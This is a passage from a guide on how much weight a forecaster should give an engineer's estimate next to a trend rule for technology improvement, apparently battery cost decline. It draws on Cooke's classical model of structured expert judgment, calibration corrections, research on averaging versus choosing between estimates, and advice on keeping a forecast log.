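5. Suppose your best guess turns out to be badly wrong. What is the most likely reason, and what would you guess now?
6. Here are the past prices on a logarithmic scale. Would you change any of your answers, and why?
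7. What made batteries cheaper over the past ten years, and how much did each cause contribute?
8. Which of those causes is closest to a limit, what sets the limit, and what could take over?
9. Which parts of the design can you test only by building the whole battery, and which do you have to change for each customer?
10. Which improvements have already passed their tests, and how many earlier ones at that stage reached the market on time?
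11. Who knows more than you do about how fast companies will build new factories?

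## How much weight to give the answer

After the interview, the forecaster has the engineer's private estimate, a range and a stated confidence. To choose the best weight, the forecaster also needs to know the engineer's bias, the typical size of the engineer's errors (E) and how closely those errors correlate with the trend's errors (r).

### From past forecasts to a weight

If the engineer kept a dated list of forecasts, the forecaster can work out what the trend rule would have predicted on each date from the data available at the time. Subtracting the actual rate from each forecast gives two sets of errors, one for the engineer and one for the trend rule. The bias is the average of the engineer's errors. E is the typical size of the engineer's errors after subtracting the bias, and r is the correlation between the two sets of errors.

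Ten forecasts leave all three figures uncertain. Suppose the engineer's forecasts were 0.05 log points a year too low on average, with an E of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the bias is about 0.03, so some of the 0.05 may be chance. If biases of about 0.03 are common among engineers, the best correction adds back only about half of the 0.05. The correlation is even less certain, since a measured 0.5 is consistent with true values from about −0.2 to 0.86. Over that range, if the trend's typical error T is 0.067, the best weight on the engineer's forecast falls from 34% to zero.

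Ten forecasts about the same decade tell the forecaster less still, as the 2015 wind survey showed.

### Correcting the range

Suppose the engineer who expects 0.20 log points a year gives an 80% range of 0.13 to 0.27. On a bell curve, an 80% range reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the range implies a standard deviation of 0.07/1.28, or about 0.055. If the forecaster accepts that figure and the errors are uncorrelated, the engineer's estimate gets a weight of about 60%.

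Suppose the engineer's past 80% ranges held the truth only half the time. An 80% range should reach 1.28 standard deviations either side, but these reached only 0.67. The forecaster should therefore multiply the stated figure by 1.28/0.67, or 1.9, which gives about 0.10. The weight on the engineer's judgement then falls to about 30%, and the ten-year forecast moves back towards the trend, from 11-fold to 15-fold.

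| Share of 80% ranges that held the truth | Multiply the standard deviation by | Corrected E | Weight if errors are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.055 | 60% |
| 65% | 1.4 | 0.075 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 35% | 2.8 | 0.154 | 16% |

Five of the engineer's ten ranges contained the true value, but that doesn't prove that the engineer's long-run hit rate is 50%. In the experiments on question formats, 80% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. A forecaster who counts that finding as ten more questions would estimate the engineer's hit rate at 57.5%, multiply the width of the engineer's range by 1.6 and give the answer a weight of 37%.

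Without such evidence, a narrow range is a poor reason to give an answer much weight. Cooke (2022) notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that experts who gave narrow ranges were not generally the well-calibrated ones. According to an article in *Resources*, some experts gave ranges that were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time but did so less than 10% of the time.

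### Cooke's classical model

An engineer with no past forecasts can still answer test questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, built a method on this idea in the 1980s, called the classical model. Each expert on a panel answers about ten questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question.

The percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts the share s of the N answers that fell into each interval and calculates

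2N × Σ s ln(s/p).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a sum at least this large by chance. Suppose that, of ten correct answers, one falls below the expert's range, one above it, and four on each side of the median within it. The sum is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. If instead two fall below the range, three in its lower half, two in its upper half and three above it, with the halves divided at the median, the sum is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

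The information score measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over all the values the panel considered plausible. Halving the width of the expert's ranges roughly doubles the score. The true answers don't affect it, so an expert could raise it just by giving narrow ranges.

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Information scores on a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off helps make honest answers the expert's best long-run strategy. Analysts may set it at 0.05 or 0.01, or choose whichever value gives the combined forecast the best score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

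Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke allows an "expert" to be a computer program, so a forecaster with one engineer can apply the trend rule to the same questions the engineer answers and score both.

### How well performance weights have worked

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts. Of these, 140 (26%) passed the calibration test at the 5% level, according to the supplement *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. Most panels had one or two who passed. A forecaster who picks a single expert without testing will therefore usually get someone whose ranges can't be taken at face value.

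The researchers tested the weights by setting them on 80% of the questions in a study and scoring the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weights gave a higher combined score than equal weights. The advantage was greatest when one expert received all the weight.

Performance weighting helped by giving narrower ranges, not by improving calibration. On the held-back questions, the calibration score averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. For single best guesses, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted mixture. Mixing the experts' distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large, so it achieved most of the improvement over averaging medians.

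*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares the best expert with the panel in 33 earlier studies. The best expert's combined score was typically 1.84 times that of the equally weighted panel, and the performance-weighted panel's was 1.83 times the best expert's. These figures overstate the performance of the best expert and the performance-weighted panel, because the analysts used the same questions to choose the best expert, set the weights and measure the result. On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

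### Objections to test scores

Ten questions are enough to show only large differences between experts, as Cooke acknowledges. An expert whose 90% ranges contained six of the ten correct answers could score 0.10 and pass, while one whose ranges contained eight could score 0.83. If their ranges were equally narrow, the second expert would get 89% of the weight because of a difference of two answers. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, leaving out three questions could change an expert's weight from 100% to zero.

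Cooke replies that the differences on real panels are usually large enough for a crude test to detect. Colson and Cooke put the typical ratio between the best and worst calibration scores on a panel at 890,000. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck could explain the differences by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. About a fifth of the studies may still have had no real differences between panel members.

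It's harder to show that skill on test questions carries over to a ten-year rate. Cooke and colleagues accept that it might not, if something peculiar to the test questions caused the differences between experts. Shuffling the answers can't settle this, because it uses only the test questions. The 49 studies covered subjects such as volcanoes, infections and airport safety, but not how fast a technology would improve. An engineer who knows last year's cell prices to within a few per cent may still misjudge how they will change over the next decade.

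Better test questions would resemble the forecast. The forecaster could show the engineer ten years of costs for a less familiar technology, without naming it, and ask for the average rate of change over the following ten. This would test how the engineer extends a trend and judges uncertainty, but not what the engineer knows about batteries.

Equal weights are also hard to improve on. McAndrew and colleagues report that more elaborate weights have brought only marginal improvements, and that researchers haven't agreed on a best method. Robert Clemen tested the classical model on 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Other researchers later ran a test on 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

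Colson and Cooke answer that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the mixture gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head a 32% chance. Their own method of leaving out a fifth of the questions reduces this problem, but Cooke helped write the main studies in the method's favour.

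For a forecaster with one engineer, the test is more useful for correcting ranges than for setting exact weights.

### A default weight

Many engineers have neither a list of forecasts nor time for a test. The forecaster then has to assume that the engineer resembles other practitioners. The best weight to give the engineer's answer depends on how its error compares with the trend's.

| Engineer's typical error relative to the trend's | Weight if r = 0 | Weight if r = 0.3 | Weight if r = 0.5 |
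|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 64% | 70% | 77% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 times | 20% | 11% | 0% |

In most of the comparisons with outcomes, practitioners did somewhat worse than a good trend rule or no better. A reasonable default is therefore to give the engineer's answer a weight of a quarter when the trend rests on ten or more years of data. No study has tested that figure, but it is fairly safe. In the example, where E is 0.10 and T is 0.067, a weight of 25% is more accurate than the trend alone at any correlation below 0.53, about twice the limit for an equal average. If the engineer is as accurate as the trend, the best weight is half, but using a quarter raises the typical error by only about 7% at a correlation of 0.3. With the default weight, the trend's 0.30 and the engineer's 0.20 combine to give 0.275, or a 16-fold improvement over ten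 years.

### Averaging or choosing

Given two estimates, some forecasters choose the one they think is more likely to be right and ignore the other. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared this with taking an equal average. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show that when errors are independent and unbiased, the average is better until one source's squared error is three times the other's, or its typical error is about 1.7 times as large.

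Correlation between the errors lowers that threshold to 1.4 times at a correlation of 0.34 and 1.3 times at 0.5. In the example, the engineer's error is 1.5 times the trend's, so an equal average is more accurate than the trend alone if the errors are uncorrelated, but less accurate if their correlation is 0.34.

Choosing also requires knowing who is better. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, describe an economist who was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

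People tend to underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about five forecasters who typically misjudged a film audience by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Of the 96, 67 thought the average of the five forecasts would be wrong by 30. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, it would be wrong by only about 15.

Weighting the two forecasts unequally usually beats both strategies, even if the weights are only roughly right. Suppose the forecaster in the example, with uncorrelated errors, thinks the engineer's squared error is three times as large as it really is. The engineer's weight falls from 31% to 13%, but the typical error of the combined forecast rises only from 0.056 to 0.060. If the forecaster instead thinks the squared error is a third of its real size, the engineer's weight rises to 57% and the typical error is 0.064, still below the trend's 0.067.

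### Forecasters who hold on to their own figure

A forecaster who has spent a week fitting a trend may treat the trend as their own opinion and the engineer's figure as advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people who made an estimate, saw someone else's and could revise their own. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards advice described as low in quality, 37% towards neutral advice and 48% towards high-quality advice. When both people are equally accurate, the best move is 50% of the way.

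People's reactions vary widely around these averages. In one experiment that Mannes and colleagues describe, people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time and roughly averaged the two only 17.5% of the time. A forecaster may likewise ignore one engineer's estimate and adopt the next engineer's outright.

A forecaster whose own figure comes from a good trend isn't always wrong to give advice little weight. In the example, moving 37% of the way towards the engineer's figure would be too much. The greater danger is choosing the weight after hearing the answer, when a welcome figure can easily make the engineer seem more expert. The forecaster should write down a provisional weight before the interview and change it afterwards only for a reason that would apply equally if the figure had been higher or lower.

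It may also help to have someone else combine the two figures. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two estimates from others.

### What a second engineer adds

A second engineer helps most if the two make different mistakes. The table continues the example and assumes that every engineer's typical error is 0.10. It also assumes that engineers from different firms have in common only the errors caused by future shocks nobody can foresee, and that two colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.8.

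| Engineers consulted | Total weight on engineers | Typical error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.067 |
| One | 22% | 0.063 |
| Two colleagues | 25% | 0.063 |
| Two from different firms | 37% | 0.061 |
| Ten from different firms | 74% | 0.053 |

The colleague's judgement adds almost nothing. Even an engineer with a typical error of 0.13 would add more, if they worked elsewhere and the only errors they shared with the first engineer came from unforeseeable shocks. Those shocks alone cause a typical error of 0.047, which asking more engineers cannot remove.

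Mannes and colleagues found that the average estimate of three to six well-chosen judges consistently beat that of the judge with the best record, and did at least as well as the average of everyone's. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from experiments and 28,000 economic forecasts. A forecaster with time for a few more interviews should therefore look for two or three people with different employers and sources of information, rather than the single best one.

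### When to depart from the default

Rough weights do nearly as well as exact ones, so a forecaster needs only four: zero, a tenth, a quarter and a half. These are rules of thumb, based on the evidence about practitioners rather than on a direct test.

The engineer's judgement should get closer to half the weight if it names a mechanism that the forecaster can check by arithmetic, as Moore did when he claimed that designers had almost no wasted space left on a chip. A short data series also justifies more weight. An engineer who has foreseen a lasting change could deserve more than half.

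A private fact that the forecaster can verify, such as a factory's test results, deserves more trust than the engineer's opinion based on it. If possible, the forecaster should add the fact to the trend data or to the forecast of production. The forecaster should then return the engineer's opinion to its usual weight, because any extra weight would count the same fact twice.

A weight of one tenth is enough for a general impression that progress "must slow down soon", since the forecaster can build a slowdown into the trend with a formula. One tenth is also enough if the engineer's employer has a financial stake in the question, unless the answer goes against that interest. An engineer who has only extended the same price series the forecaster is using should get no weight, however senior they are. The forecaster can check this by asking how the engineer arrived at the figure.

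### Keeping a break separate

Averaging the engineer's estimate with the trend makes sense when both are uncertain estimates of the same steady rate. It makes less sense when the engineer expects a break in the trend. Suppose the trend is 0.30 log points a year, and the engineer says that a new process will raise the rate to 0.60 if it works. Over ten years, the improvement would be about 20-fold without the process and 400-fold with it. Giving the engineer's estimate a quarter of the weight produces a 43-fold forecast, and a company that planned for 43-fold would be badly prepared for either outcome.

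Cooke and colleagues give a starker example. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Mixing the two distributions keeps both possibilities.

The forecaster should therefore present the new process as a separate scenario with its own probability. To estimate that probability, the forecaster can start with the share of earlier processes at the same stage that reached mass production, then adjust it for the engineer's evidence. The weight given to the engineer's judgement is a different quantity and a worse starting point. The engineer should also name an event that would show which scenario is coming true, such as a pilot line reaching a certain yield by 2028.

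### Keeping a log

Most engineers lack a record of their past estimates, but a forecaster who consults them regularly can build one. Each entry should give the date, the exact question, the trend forecast, the engineer's private estimate and range, and the weight the forecaster gave that estimate and why. It should also say when the forecaster will score the answer and from which data series. Entries for engineers whose advice the forecaster rejected are just as important, because without them the log will show only how well the trusted engineers did.

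Yearly milestones let the forecaster check the ranges long before the ten years are over, but the weight given to the engineer's answer should change slowly. A real test of the engineer in the example would take about 32 independent ten-year forecasts, so the forecaster could treat the default weight of 25% as if it were based on 30 past forecasts. If the first five outcomes suggest a weight of 60%, the new weight is (30 × 25% + 5 × 60%)/35, or 30%.
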